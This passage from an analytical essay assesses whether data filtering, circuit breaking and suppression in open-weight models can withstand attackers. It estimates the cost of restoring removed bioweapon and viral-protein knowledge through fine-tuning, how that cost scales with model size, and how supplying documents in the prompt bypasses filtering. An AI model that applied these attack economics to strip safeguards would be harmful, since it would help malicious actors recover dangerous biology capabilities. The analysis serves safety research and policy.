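At the faster rate, even a perfect safeguard could not achieve this for a model like O'Brien's, because the $90,000 cost of starting from scratch would fall to about $1,200 in three years. $10,000 is also a small expense for anyone who can pay for a laboratory.

The faster rate may overstate how quickly fine-tuning an old model will get cheaper. Some of the improvement in methods comes from better designs for new models, which don't help someone who has downloaded an old one. But that person could train a new model instead, so the upper limit would keep falling at the faster rate.

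These sums leave out the cost of obtaining suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining it could become the main obstacle, and they did not release the documents they had removed. They fine-tuned on an existing collection from the designers of WMDP, who spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Someone who wanted truly dangerous material would have to find it and work out which of it was correct.

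If assembling the text cost $50,000, the $50 cost of fine-tuning would hardly matter. The expense would be a serious barrier for the first attacker, but the collected text could then be used on every filtered model, and others could copy it as easily as a software crack.

For some specialised models, the data left out of training is already public. Maiwald and colleagues studied models trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins, which scientists share in open databases. They removed viral proteins from the training data and then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Recovering the lost performance cost no more than about $80, even for their largest model, which has three billion weights.

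### Whether larger models are harder to teach

The most dangerous models will probably be much larger than the ones in these experiments. A simple way to describe how the cost of removal, C, might grow with the number of weights, N, is

C = C₀(N / N₀)ᵏ,

where C₀ is the known cost for a model of size N₀. Processing one token takes computing power roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If models of every size need the same amount of text to relearn a subject, k is therefore 1. If larger models need more text, k is above 1.

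Take $200 as a generous figure for a model with seven billion weights, and suppose a developer wants the $740,000 barrier for one with 700 billion. Then

k = log(740,000 / 200) / log(700 / 7) ≈ 1.8.

For the $27,000 barrier, k would need to be about 1.1.

Two of the 2026 studies measured recovery at several sizes. Neither gives a value for k, but their results allow rough estimates:

| Protection | Number of weights | Estimated k |
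|---|---|---|
| Filtering of viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 150 million to 3 billion | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| The same, two largest models only | 650 million to 3 billion | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Filtering of medical documents (Glarou and Jaggi) | 113 million to 1 billion | 0.9 |
| The same, with active suppression | 113 million to 1 billion | 1.8 |

With filtering alone, k seems to be close to 1. Removal from the 700-billion-weight model would then cost about $20,000 today, which is below both targets. If k were 1.3, it would cost about $80,000, which is enough for the lower target.

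Active suppression has the necessary k, but the starting cost of an attack is tiny. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues used, the computing for Glarou and Jaggi's attack on their largest model would cost about four cents. If k stayed at 1.8 up to 700 billion weights, the cost would reach roughly $5,000, but extending a trend to a model almost 700 times larger is little better than a guess. Matching an unfiltered model's predictions of medical text is also a different task from answering expert questions, and may take far less training.

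Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Both can be right if the computing needed for fine-tuning grows as Nᵏ, where N is model size and k is between 1 and 2. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so the computing for the original training grew roughly as N² and the share changed as Nᵏ⁻², which falls as N grows. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so the share changed as Nᵏ⁻¹, which rises.

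Size also matters because few people can fine-tune the largest models. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But one of those attackers could still publish a fine-tuned model.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model whose training data was filtered to leave out a subject can still use information about it from the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly from memory but well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Anyone who connects such a model to a search engine may therefore get around some of the filtering without changing the model's weights.

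O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could read it without a model's help. That is a good answer when the person needs one fact, but a weaker one for a novice who needs someone to explain twenty papers, notice where they conflict and work out why an experiment failed. The test doesn't show how much a filtered model could help such a novice, because each question came with a short passage that made the answer obvious.

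Circuit breaking filled a gap left by filtering: it made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of protections withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights, but stopping a model from using text it is given means suppressing an ability it needs for everything else. That ability is still in the attacker's copy of the model, just as a film is still on a copy-protected disc, and the attacker can try to unlock it.

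### Neighbouring knowledge and lost science

A capable model might also work out the filtered-out material from what it still knows. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can combine scattered pieces of information into general knowledge, and they leave open whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

The protein experiments are somewhat reassuring because, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, larger models did not make up for what the filter had removed. Over that range, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while the filtered ones improved only about 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

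Most of the effect, though, came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. A filter could therefore seem to work when results are averaged over all viruses, but fail on the one that matters most.

Stricter filtering leaves a model less to infer from, but it also removes more useful science. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to test whether their models still knew ordinary biology. They found that filtering did little damage, but they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove. Those are the subjects most likely to suffer, and vaccine researchers need them. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt chemistry and biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, suppressing medicine damaged biology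 more than less closely related subjects.

Filtering training data is best suited to subjects such as weapons biology, where the harmful task depends on precise facts that appear in a small part of the data and that few people need for other purposes. For some other dangers, there may be no good way to separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. The knowledge that helps someone break into a computer, for example, also helps its owner find and repair the flaw. Other harmful behaviour requires hardly any specialised knowledge. A model can learn to be abusive from ordinary language, and experiments with removing toxic text have not made models reliably safer.

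Those few people could use a different version of the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method called knowledge localisation, which steers what a model learns about a dangerous subject into a chosen set of weights during training. The developer deletes those weights before release. The method tolerates some labelling mistakes, because part of what the model learns from a mislabelled document ends up in the same weights. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run can produce two models this way. A developer could publish the one without the dangerous knowledge and let vetted researchers use the other on the developer's servers.
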